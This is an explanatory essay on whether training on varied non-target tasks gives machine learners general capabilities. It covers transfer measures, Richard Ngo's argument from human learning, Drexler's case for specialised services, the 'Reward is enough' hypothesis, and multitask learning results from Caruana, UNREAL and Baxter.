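# Whether training on varied non-target tasks produces general capabilities in machine learners

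## What counts as a non-target task, transfer and general capability

Transfer is the change in a learner's performance on one task caused by training on another. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists began studying it in machines in the 1990s. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers spend much of training on tasks whose output they don't need, such as predicting the next word of an old web page. People also do modern jobs with skills that come from evolution and childhood. Some researchers infer that broad training could give machines abstraction, communication and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, know and want), and that machines could then apply these skills to work they never trained on. This inference is about capability, meaning what a learner can do, and not about its goals.

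In a small experiment reported in *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that accepts images as well as text on choosing moves in Snake, the arcade game in which a growing snake eats apples on a grid. The training included no equations or worked solutions, but the model's average score on three sets of illustrated maths problems still rose from 47.7% to 49.4%. The gain is small, but any gain is surprising because Snake isn't mathematics.

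### Target and non-target tasks

Mathematics is the target task here, meaning the one the developer wants done and uses to judge the learner. Snake is a non-target task, one that the developer uses in training without wanting its output for its own sake. These labels depend on the developer's purpose, so a company selling Snake opponents would swap them. An auxiliary task is a non-target task trained alongside the target task to improve performance on it. For example, a robot learning to fetch cups might also be trained to predict what its camera will show next.

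Three properties of such training are easy to confuse. A task is non-economic if nobody would pay for its output. A skill is incidental if the training that produced it aimed at something else. Training is varied if it covers many different tasks. Practising the game Snake is non-economic, and any maths skill it produces is incidental, but training on a single game is hardly varied. Training a model on algebra exercises to teach it algebra is also non-economic, but the resulting skill is not incidental. If a firm trains a model on its own invoices, legal letters and bug reports, the training is varied but none of the tasks are non-economic. Training a model to predict web text has all three properties, so it is a poor guide to which of them matters. If a model trained this way is good at law, the reason may be the variety of its training, and the task's lack of economic value may be irrelevant.

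Task diversity is how many different skills or directions of variation the training tasks cover, which is different from the amount of training data. For example, a million Snake boards provide a lot of data but very little diversity.

General capability is ability that improves performance on many different tasks, including tasks absent from training. The concept is still imprecise. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described it in several ways: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He suggested that a system can handle a narrow domain with memorised rules of thumb, but that all of these abilities require it to do more with less. The range of environments a system can cope with is the easiest of the three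 to test.

### Near transfer, far transfer, and where one task ends

Transfer is near when the two tasks share much of their content and form, and far when they share little. *Cognitive Training*, a paper on attempts to raise people's general ability through practice, gives algebra helping with geometry as an example of near transfer and algebra helping with Chinese as an example of far transfer. The boundary is a judgement call in less clear cases. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* identifies no official method for sorting tests into near and far, and uses rough guidelines instead.

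Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed this vagueness for a century of unresolved argument about far transfer in people. They described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for all far transfer. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, lists knowledge domain, physical place, time, function, social setting and modality among these dimensions. Some, such as physical place, barely apply to a language model. Others apply well. Snake and maths differ in knowledge domain but are similar in form, since in both the model looks at a picture, writes out its reasoning and gives a short answer. Some of the gain could come from practice at that format.

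Whether transfer took place can depend on how one divides up tasks. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against copies of itself. Suppose it then beats a human grandmaster whose style it has never encountered. This is transfer to an unpractised task if beating copies of itself and beating humans count as separate tasks, but not if chess counts as a single task. No further experiment could settle which description is right, because both describe the same games.

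The solution is to state what changed between training and test instead of counting tasks. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) does roughly this, classifying methods by how the training and target tasks may differ in the space where the learner operates, its goals and its available actions. When AlphaZero plays a new opponent, the board, legal moves and goal stay the same. Between Snake and mathematics, nearly all of these change. Success against an unfamiliar opponent is therefore little reason to expect success when the tasks differ this much.

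### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a language model usually predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the piece that really came next more probable. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why this task might teach a model so much. Internet text records the results of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that predicts the text better also models those results better.

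Fine-tuning is later training on worked examples, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts without examples to imitate and receives a reward for the outcome, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Taylor and Stone compare this to learning a game by being told whether you won, but never what the correct move was. RL takes place in an environment, a simulated setting with rules, permitted actions and a reward.

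Any of these stages can raise a score by giving the model a new ability or by getting it to use one it already had, which researchers call elicitation. The measures below do not distinguish the two.

### Measuring transfer

Two quantities cover most of what follows.

*Transfer gain* = target score after non-target training − target score without it

*Relative transfer* = transfer gain ÷ gain on the target task from spending the same budget on the target task itself

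Transfer gain shows whether the non-target training helped. Relative transfer shows whether it was a sensible use of the budget. Take a model that has to sort insurance claims, with these invented numbers and an equal budget for each kind of training:

| Extra training (invented example) | Score on claims | Gain | Relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | – |
| Insurance claims (the target task) | 60% | +20 | – |
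| Logic puzzles | 46% | +6 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 |
| Imitating chess commentary | 35% | −5 | −5 ÷ 20 = −0.25 |

The puzzles help, though the same budget spent on claims would have helped over three times as much. The chess commentary hurts performance, which is called negative transfer. Xie and colleagues observed this in practice when their model's maths score fell to 38.0% after they trained it to imitate Snake moves instead of earning rewards for them.

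The puzzles' 6-point gain might be luck if the test has only 200 questions, because the standard error is then about 3.5 points on a score near 40% and about 5 points on the difference between two such scores (if their errors are independent). Relative transfer is also unreliable when direct training achieves little. If the claims data had raised the score by only 2 points, the puzzles' relative transfer would have been 3.0, mostly because the claims data was poor.

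A published index has a similar weakness. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models on maths, then divided the average gain on other tests by the average gain on maths and multiplied by 100. This compares one training run's effects on two sets of tests, so it isn't relative transfer as defined above. Two of their fine-tuned models had almost the same scores on the other reasoning tests, but one got 68.6 on the index and the other 741.5, mainly because the second had barely improved at maths. The index also expresses each gain as a fraction of the starting score, so on a planning test where the original model scored 10.7%, a rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of over 500% and dominates the average.

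Transfer gain compares scores before any practice on the target task, a measure Taylor and Stone call the jumpstart, so it misses how fast a model learns the task afterwards. Taylor and Stone also track the final level a learner reaches, the total reward it collects on the way and the time it needs to reach a set threshold. Two models might both start at 40% on insurance claims, with one needing a hundred examples to reach 60% and the other ten thousand. This difference matters because fast learning on the job is a large part of what people seem to get from childhood.

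### What a good study controls

The minimum comparison is with the same base model, on the same test, without the non-target training. A comparison with sham training is better still, because any extra training might lead a model to answer in a more useful style. Xie and colleagues included one by rewarding their model for matching random Snake moves, which brought almost no overall improvement.

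Studies often lack an equal-budget comparison. In the Snake study, a rival model built from the same base model but trained on maths reached 50.1%. A different team trained the rival, and nothing shows that the budgets matched, so dividing the gains (1.7 by 2.4) does not give a reliable relative transfer, though the result would be about 0.7. Taylor and Stone note that researchers may count the time spent on the earlier task or disregard it as already spent, and most of the methods they surveyed ignored it. Ignoring it is fair if the training has already happened, but doesn't help a developer decide whether to build a thousand games.

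Held-out tasks, which researchers use only for testing, guard against memorisation. To check for overlap, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The distance between training and test tasks also matters. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, improvement may be mere reuse of a template, and that if training and test tasks have nothing in common, failure does not show that the model cannot learn from experience. Claims about general capability still need distant tests, so a sensible design includes tests at several distances.

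Finally, a study needs several base models, since one model may have quirks or half-formed abilities that others lack. Huan and colleagues first audited over 20 existing models, which differed in size, data and architecture as well as in training method. To isolate the effect of the method, they then trained a single base model on the same maths questions, once by fine-tuning on another model's solutions and once by RL. Repeating this controlled experiment on several base models would combine the breadth of the audit with the experiment's ability to identify a cause.

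### Why correlated scores are weak evidence

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one statistical factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests.

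Correlated scores on different tests do not show transfer. Consider ten skills, each of which a model can learn only from data about that skill. If a laboratory tripled its budget and bought three times as much data for all ten, its new model would beat the old one on every test. Across many such models, the scores would correlate almost perfectly, because the models with more data for one skill would have more data for the others too. Yet deleting the data for any one skill would leave the other nine scores unchanged.

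Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately, from a "deep" world, where one underlying ability raises all the scores. The benchmark data look roughly the same in both. Krakauer adds reasons to distrust an analogy with human test-takers: each model is built to improve on the last, models learn from overlapping text, and laboratories optimise for known benchmarks.

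Statistical controls help somewhat. When Kearns removed the effect of model size from scores on 19 subtasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect differences in training, since two equally large models may have been trained on very different amounts of text. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense scores predict performance on other language tasks. After controls for size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant. Even so, commonsense scores improved predictions for unfamiliar model families on some tasks.

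The exceptions to the general pattern slightly favour the contingent world. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks onto a single capability scale, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one involving images, which looks like the result of Anthropic working on coding. Epoch AI found a similar split, with Claude models strong at tasks that require acting on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced maths, but called it only weak evidence. It proposed a better test, which is to find an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and see whether it improves along with the rest. Outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which abilities would count as unusual.

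## The argument from how humans acquired general skills

People run companies, design bridges and draft tax laws, although neither evolution nor early childhood gave anyone practice at these tasks. Richard Ngo built an argument on this observation in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does about as well as people on a wide range of tasks, might threaten humanity's existence. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs and doesn't depend on the report's claims about danger. Split into numbered premises, it runs as follows:

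1. Nearly all human learning, counting both evolution and childhood, took place on tasks other than modern jobs.
2. Adults do those jobs by reusing the skills and knowledge they gained that way.
3. The skills that matter most are abstraction, communication and theory of mind.
4. Machines can gain such skills from tasks with plentiful data, even if those tasks are unlike the target.
5. Some jobs, such as running a company, are impractical to train for directly, because examples are few and nobody can simulate the work well enough.

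Ngo concludes that developers will reach human-level performance on such jobs by training systems mostly on something else.

Premises 1 to 4 concern whether this kind of training can work, while premise 5 concerns whether it is needed. A critic can therefore accept that broad training produces general skills but still think it unnecessary for building useful AI. Ngo's best-known opponent holds roughly this position.

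The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Premises 1 to 3 are about people, so no experiment on a neural network could confirm them. At most, these premises show that one kind of learner, with one kind of brain and history, picked up general skills from unrelated tasks. Premise 4 is about machines, and researchers can test it by training a model on dissimilar tasks and measuring its performance on held-out ones. Premise 5 is about the supply of data and simulators, and someone could refute it by using direct training alone to build a model that runs a company well.

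### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

Ngo starts by defining intelligence, following DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A system could acquire this ability in two ways. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system separately for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, the system draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no training on them.

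Ngo compares task-based AI to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. The reinforcement learning agents of 2020 fit this description because they played Go or StarCraft very well after a huge amount of practice but could do nothing else. Ngo's examples of the generalisation-based approach were GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that were trained to predict text and could then do many language tasks.

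Ngo calls the two approaches ends of a spectrum, because the way people divide work into tasks is partly arbitrary. In his example, AlphaZero playing a human could count as the same task as playing itself or as a new one. The two are very similar either way, so AlphaZero is near the task-based end. A system's place on the spectrum depends on how much practice it needs at a new task and how different that task is from anything it has done. An agent that needs ten million games to learn a new board game is near the task-based end, even if it eventually learns the game.

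Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. His argument for needing general systems therefore applies to jobs that are hard to get data for, which intellectually demanding jobs aren't always.

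### The head of a company

Ngo's main example is the chief executive, whose job includes setting strategy, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. Ngo sees a difficulty in training a system on each of these tasks in turn, because the right answer to each depends on context. Whom a firm should hire, for example, depends on its industry, size, location, culture, rivals and relations with governments, and on how all of these will change over the coming decades.

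To train a system for this job by reinforcement learning, a developer needs somewhere for it to practise. A chess simulator only has to apply the rules of chess. A simulator for company heads would have to reproduce customers, employees, regulators and competitors well enough that a strategy which worked in the simulation would also work outside it. Ngo thought this virtually impossible. (CEO-Bench, a later benchmark built around the job, shows that people have at least begun to try.)

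The alternative is to learn from real company heads, but there aren't many of them. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 heads of large firms each made one major decision a month for five years, their records would hold 600,000 decisions. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, thousands of times as many, for much simpler tasks. The records would also be poor training data, because the results of a merger may take years to appear and by then are mixed with the effects of a recession or a new competitor.

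Ngo therefore proposes training an agent on tasks with unlimited data instead, such as following instructions in a simulated world. The simulation needn't resemble a company, because its purpose is to teach planning and fast learning, which the agent would then use to learn the real job. Ngo makes the same argument for scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on what it already knows. Those 600,000 decisions are far too few for a network that starts from nothing, but might be plenty for one that already understands wages, contracts and rivalry. Scarcity is therefore a good argument against training a company head from scratch, but not against adding a final stage of direct training after broad earlier training, which Ngo's proposal allows.

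In the later interview with Filan, Ngo gave a related reason to expect this job to be automated late. He expected AI systems to beat people at a wide range of tasks lasting minutes, hours or perhaps a day before they could handle work lasting six months or a year, such as starting a company. He guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the one before. Data on long tasks is also scarce almost by definition, because a year-long project produces one result a year.

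### What people bring to their jobs

The claim that nearly all human learning was for something else (premise 1) relies on counting evolution as a kind of training. In Ngo's account, evolution gave the species rapid learning, the processing of sights and movements, and social skills. Childhood then refined these and added language and a detailed knowledge of society. Some childhood learning is closer to job training than the premise suggests, because children who practise reading and arithmetic at school are practising parts of office work. This is only a minor problem for the premise, since Ngo says "almost all" and pupils don't practise running an insurance company.

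Premise 2, that adults do their jobs by reusing these skills, faces a more obvious objection. Surgeons train for many years, and chief executives have usually spent a long time in lower management jobs. Ngo's claim that people become good chief executives with little further training is true only in comparison with the history of the species or the billions of steps that a game-playing agent takes, but that is the comparison his argument needs. Even a long career supplies very few examples by the standards of reinforcement learning, so something people learned earlier must be helping them learn more from each one.

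Ngo says that humans were fortunate to have skills that weren't too specific to their ancestral environment. But those skills fit modern jobs partly because people invented jobs that other people could do. A job that required memorising ten thousand names at one hearing would stay vacant, and people would organise the work some other way. Machines get no such help when they take on work designed for people. The objection has limits, since people worked out quantum physics even though nobody designed it to suit the human mind.

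Human transfer has also been uneven. Ngo notes that evolution had little time to select for mathematical reasoning or skill with language, and he expects machines to find easy improvements there. In the interview with Filan, he described people as relatively good at gathering resources, hunting and fighting, but not very specialised for mathematical research or economics. Their unrelated training made humans good enough to do this work, but probably not as good as a learner could be.

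The general skills in premise 3 include abstraction, communication and theory of mind. Abstraction lets people extract the structure that different situations share, so they needn't learn about each one separately. Someone who understands what a bottleneck is can find one in a kitchen, a port or a court system. Communication and theory of mind let people share what they have worked out, and Ngo argues that this sharing is why humans can make great progress over years or decades without further evolution.

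Ngo's choice of these three is a plausible judgement, but he doesn't measure how much each contributes or how they compare with plain knowledge. Much of what an engineer can do comes from books that other people wrote. Ngo told Filan that people underrate cultural evolution, through which intelligence is spread over many people rather than held by any one of them. If accumulated knowledge accounts for most of human ability, a machine might become very capable by absorbing that knowledge directly, with less need to acquire the skills that first produced it.

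A harder problem is that the argument infers what a task requires from how people do it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later write-up, starts from the point that AI systems had met several of the field's "grand challenges" while being far less general than people had expected. Its first example is chess. People play chess with the general faculties they use for everything else, and observers inferred that a machine would need something similar, but it didn't. The same mistake is possible with company heads, so premises 1 to 3 cannot establish premise 5 even if all three are true. Premise 5 has to rest on the facts about data and simulation.

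### Many specialised services in place of one general system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case that useful AI does not require a general agent. He proposed that general capability could belong to a large collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating text, designing a part or developing new services. Ngo cites Drexler for the claim that the task-based approach will scale to superhuman performance on complex tasks, and says he is sceptical of it.

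Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service is a tile covering part of the space, and a broader service is a larger tile. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service builds a new tile, which takes extra time, data and computing power the first time. Users care about the total area the tiles cover, so there is little reason to make any single tile enormous.

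The case for small tiles rests on how knowledge is organised. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and in parallel, which works because these fields depend very little on one another. Drexler sees little benefit in merging them. A chemical plant needs someone to coordinate its specialists, but the coordinator's knowledge only partly overlaps with theirs. On this view, separate services would handle the company head's hiring, finance and speech-writing, and another service would manage them.

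Drexler adds an example from machine translation. In a 2017 system, one component passed fragments of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they learned to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning these roles. Drexler takes this as a sign that division of labour is natural in machines as well as firms. Yet the specialists were trained together in one system on a single objective, so the example fits Ngo's view at least as well. It shows that a broadly trained model can contain specialists, but gives no reason to train them separately.

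In arguing for the single system, Ngo told Filan that machine learning works very well when one feedback signal adjusts all the parts of a system at once, because the parts then learn to work together. Separately built services have to cooperate through the interfaces their designers came up with. Ngo does expect advanced systems to divide labour, but as copies of one general system that split a hard task into pieces.

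Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He published this shortly before GPT-2 appeared, and single language models now answer questions in chemistry, finance, engineering and customer service, which counts against this part of his case. His economic point holds up better. A firm that translates a billion documents a year may well prefer a small model that only translates, whatever a larger one can do.

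Drexler accepts more of Ngo's argument than their disagreement suggests. He writes that a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history or engineering, and from training on an indefinitely broad range of text. He calls it plausible that human-like learning from human-like experience is essential for general learning ability, because the only known example of general intelligence arose that way. He also thinks developers could extract skills from a system with open-ended training and apply them to bounded tasks, which may be easier than having a new system learn those skills from experience. All of this is compatible with premise 4, but Drexler rejects the idea that the generality has to end up in one agent that does everything.

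That still leaves the parts of a company head's job that no existing service covers. Drexler proposes building missing services on demand, but that takes training data, and Ngo argued that for this job the data doesn't exist and nobody can simulate it. Drexler also expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions, with suggestions from AI systems. That might make an artificial company head unnecessary, but a system that suggests excellent strategies needs much the same ability as one that carries them out.

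Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, suggested that narrow systems might fill the gap by building the training for other narrow systems, without any general agent being involved. One system could write scenarios, another could play the competitors and a third could grade the results, and together they would train a specialist in running companies. Ngo's report grants that a "herculean" research and engineering effort, with help from other task-based systems, might produce superhuman performance on these jobs by direct training. But he expects generalisation-based systems to do the jobs long before such an effort becomes possible.

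This is a forecast, and Gleave's arrangement could still take fewer resources than Ngo supposed. The better reply is that the systems that build the training would themselves need to understand business. Inventing a realistic price war requires a fair grasp of how firms, customers and courts behave, and distinguishing a good strategy from a lucky one requires even more. That leaves unexplained how these systems would acquire such knowledge, since examples are scarce for them too. They might learn from economic history, court records and management textbooks, but that would be broad learning from data-rich sources, much as Ngo proposed.

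### Studying and practising a new task

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, also questioned the distinction between the two approaches. When a person takes up an unfamiliar job, they read about it, try it, make mistakes and improve. If an AI system did the same, it isn't obvious whether it would be generalising from earlier experience or just training on the new task.

A system that has never seen an insurance claim might find the manuals, invent practice cases, check its answers against old rulings, and handle claims well after a week. Its competence would come from practising claims, which sounds task-based, but its ability to organise that practice usefully would come from something other than practising claims. Drexler separates learning from competence for similar reasons. A system may be good at acquiring skills without yet having a given skill, or have that skill and be unable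 to acquire another.

Ngo's definition allows some practice, since it specifies "little or no" training on the new task, and he expects agents to adapt quickly to real work rather than do it perfectly at first. "Little" has to be measured against something, and one reasonable test is who arranges the practice. If engineers must build a simulator and design a reward for each new job, the approach is task-based. If the system finds its own material and needs about as much of it as a human trainee, the skill of learning has generalised, even though the system had to study for the job.

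This affects how researchers should test premise 4. A test that allows no practice would miss the ability that matters most in Ngo's account of people, who are seldom good at a job when they start. But unlimited practice would let almost any learner pass. A fair test sets the amount of practice in advance and compares models with and without the broad training.

In Gleave's proposal, a group of narrow systems write exercises for one another and grade the answers, much as a good student does alone. If the group could do this for any new job without engineers rebuilding it each time, it would be a general learner, even though its parts were narrow.

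### Whether machines can repeat the human case

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the human case gives that premise limited support. Ngo considers the possibility that general intelligence might have needed some special feature of the ancestral environment or of the human brain, such as a social arms race in which people grew cleverer by competing with other clever people. He replies that developers could recreate most such features in artificial environments and networks. Quantum effects in neurons would be very hard to simulate precisely, but he thinks conditions in the brain are too messy for intelligence to depend on them.

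The reply shows that there is no obvious barrier to machines acquiring general skills, but it doesn't show what developers should build. If a wide range of environments would produce general skills, then training on many cheap tasks should show progress early. If only a rare combination would produce them, developers could spend a great deal on simulated worlds and get agents that are good only at those worlds. Ngo has elsewhere called these the easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses. Human existence is compatible with both, because under either one, any species that considers the question must already have acquired general skills.

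The Snake experiment tests premise 4 on a very small scale, because its training task had plenty of data and looked nothing like the maths problems. The gain was under two points, far short of the skills needed to run a company. The premise also covers training tasks that partly resemble the target, the most important of which is text prediction. Text data is plentiful, but a large collection of it already contains business plans, court judgments and speeches by company heads, so the training is closer to the target than Ngo's simulated world would be.

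### One reward in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, so that reward is enough to produce them. They contrasted this with the usual practice of defining a separate problem for each ability, such as object recognition for perception or next-word prediction for language.

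*Reward is Enough* gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To earn much of it, the robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them without breaking them and remember where they go. It would do better still if it could follow conversation well enough to foresee a dinner party, and persuade children to make less mess. The robot acquires perception, memory, language and social skills because it repeatedly needs them to keep a kitchen with people in it clean, even though nobody trains it on those skills separately. According to Wang's review of the paper, the hypothesis is that agents that learn this way could show most if not all of these abilities, and that powerful ones could amount to a solution to artificial general intelligence.

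The evidence from humans doesn't favour Ngo's account over that of Silver and colleagues. Ngo describes people as having trained on many tasks unlike their jobs. One can equally say that evolution applied a single criterion, reproductive success, in a world rich enough to make many abilities useful. The accounts differ mostly in where the variety comes from. In Ngo's, developers supply it by choosing many tasks, whereas Silver and colleagues expect one environment to supply it. A kitchen can therefore have high task diversity even though the reward never changes.

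The accounts differ more over transfer. The robot acquires its skills incidentally, but it does so by learning to clean, which may be exactly what its owner wants, so the example need not involve a non-target task. The hypothesis also predicts only the abilities that the environment requires. These include generalisation, since a robot that could cope only with familiar messes would lose reward, but coping with new messes is near transfer. To train an AI to head a company this way, developers would need an environment that rewards what company heads do, and Ngo thought nobody could build such a simulator.

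In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis of *Reward is enough* so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeatedly asserts that reward would account for what we observe without offering specific evidence. The complaint about evidence is fair. It also points to a confusion between explaining an ability and producing one. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) introduces an interview with Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper, with a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which maximising reward may be enough to *understand* intelligence. One can understand a squirrel's memory as serving its appetite without knowing how to train a machine to remember. *Reward is enough* moves from explaining intelligence to a method for producing it with the word "accordingly", and that method needs experimental support.

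A published response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes a different part of the argument, the use of a single number as the reward. This objection matters a lot if the robot must weigh clean plates against broken ones, but less for whether its skills would carry over to other work.

Roitblat's worry about vagueness applies to premise 4 too. If a kitchen robot never learns to talk, a defender of *Reward is enough* can say that the kitchen wasn't a rich enough environment. If a thousand games fail to improve a model's business sense, a defender of Ngo can say that the games weren't varied enough. Both need to specify the environment and the amount of training beforehand. An experiment could then give two copies of the same model equal amounts of training, one on a single reward in a large simulated world and the other on many separate tasks, and test both on tasks neither had practised.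 If only the second did well, the result would fit Ngo's premise but not *Reward is enough*, which implies that the first should succeed.

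## How auxiliary and varied tasks shape what a learner learns

When a neural network learns several tasks, training usually adjusts many of the same parameters for each, so the network can use features it learns on one task for the others. (A feature is a property of the input that the network computes on the way to its answer, such as the position of an edge in a picture.) This is one way premise 4 of Ngo's argument could be true, since training on plentiful tasks could build features that a scarce and different-looking task also needs.

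The usual explanation for why training on many tasks would favor general features is that the tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, so a feature useful to many of them displaces a feature useful to only one. This competition matters in some experiments, but an early and thorough study found that networks gained from extra tasks even when they had capacity to spare.

### Why an extra task can help

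Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks with extra outputs for tasks related to the main one. In one experiment, the main task was to steer a car using a strip of 32 pixels from a simulated road. The extra tasks included finding the road's left edge and saying whether it had one lane or two. All the networks trained on the same images. The network with eight extra tasks made steering errors about 16% smaller than those of the best single-task network and 28% smaller than the single-task average.

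A second experiment used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was at low enough risk to be treated at home. Some of the most informative lab tests are done only after a patient is admitted, so a doctor can't use them to decide on admission. Caruana trained the network to predict the lab results as extra outputs, then ignored those outputs after training. With these extra outputs, the death rate among the patients the network rated safest was 6 to 12% lower, depending on how large a group counted as safe, although only the smaller reductions were statistically significant.

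The benefit arises because the tasks' training signals add up inside the network. Training adjusts each parameter to reduce the error, and a parameter that serves several tasks gets the sum of their adjustments. Suppose one part of the steering network responds to the road's left edge. With invented numbers, training on steering might strengthen it by 0.2, on finding the road's centre by 0.3 and on counting lanes by 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Another part responds to a speck that happens to appear in a few left-turn images. Training on steering also strengthens this part by 0.2, but the other tasks don't consistently strengthen or weaken it. The edge detector therefore grows three times as fast, even if the network has enough capacity for both parts.

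Caruana described four ways in which this summing helps:

- *Data amplification.* If two tasks depend on the same feature and their labels contain independent errors, the network can average the errors out.
- *Attribute selection.* The clearer signal also helps the network work out which inputs the feature depends on, which is hard when there are many inputs and few examples.
- *Eavesdropping.* One task may use a feature in such a complicated way that the network never discovers it from that task alone. If another task makes the feature easy to learn, the first can use it.
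- *Representation bias.* When several solutions fit a task equally well, the network tends to settle on one that its other tasks also favour.

Caruana tested the last of these with two artificial tasks. Each task had two good solutions, one shared with the other task and one private. Networks that learned both tasks usually found the shared solution. But when Caruana strongly biased the first task toward its private solution, the networks usually found the private solution to the second task too, although that task had no bias of its own. So learning one task also affects which features a network avoids using for another.

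Extra outputs might have helped for reasons unrelated to the information in their labels, such as by adding useful noise to the training. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra labels among the training examples, breaking only their connection to the right image or patient, and the advantage disappeared. Shuffled labels still use network capacity, so this test can't rule out that extra tasks help by leaving less capacity for memorising accidental patterns in the training data. Caruana therefore built multitask networks larger than all the single-task networks combined, and they still did better.

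These results are good evidence that auxiliary tasks help, but they are weak evidence for far transfer because all the extra tasks used the same inputs as the main one and were closely related to it. Finding the edge of the road, for example, is part of steering. Caruana also trained one network on 120 artificial functions. The more two functions had in common, the more hidden units (the network's internal computing elements) they came to share, while functions with no variable in common tended slightly to use different ones. This happened even though the network was not told which functions were related. That helps a developer who isn't sure which tasks belong together, but it also means that training on an unrelated task may not change the features used for the target task.

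### An agent with more to learn from

Auxiliary tasks are especially useful in reinforcement learning because rewards can be rare. An agent in a maze may wander for thousands of steps before it finds a reward, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this with an agent called UNREAL, in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016).

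The UNREAL agent used the same experience to learn auxiliary tasks as well as its main task. It learned to change each part of the picture on its screen as much as possible, and to predict from the last few frames whether a reward was about to arrive. Learning to change the picture taught it how its movements affect what it sees, and learning to predict rewards taught it to recognise the objects that bring them. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as earlier agents and reached 87% of expert human performance on average.

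This looks like what Caruana called eavesdropping, in which one task uses features that are easier to learn from another. Here, the agent learns visual features more easily from the pixels than from the maze reward. However, the auxiliary tasks took place in the same mazes as the test, so the result doesn't show that practice elsewhere would have helped. DeepMind later studied that question by training agents in the many worlds of XLand.

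### How many examples shared features save

Every learner considers only some of the possible answers to a problem. If it considers too many, it needs a vast number of examples to find the right one, and if it considers too few, the right one may be missing. Engineers usually set this restriction by hand. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) asked whether a learner could find a good restriction for itself by practising on many tasks from an environment, meaning a source of related tasks. For example, a learner that practises recognising each letter of an alphabet could learn to ignore small rotations, which helps with every letter.

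For neural networks, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task grows roughly as

*a* + *b*/*T*

where *T* is the number of training tasks, *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* measures how wide a choice of features the learner has. If *a* is 50 and *b* is 10,000, a learner with one task needs about 10,050 examples. With 100 tasks it needs about 150 for each, or 15,000 altogether. The total has gone up, but the cost of finding the features is now spread over a hundred tasks.

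Baxter also showed that features which work on enough training tasks will probably work on new tasks from the same environment. In one experiment Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters helped a system learn 2,600 others. Baxter's upper bound on the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to *b*, which is larger when the learner has a wider choice of features. Modern networks have an enormous choice, so they may need more training tasks before they can be trusted on a new one. The result also covers only new tasks from the same environment, and people disagree about whether, for example, games and running a company belong to the same environment.

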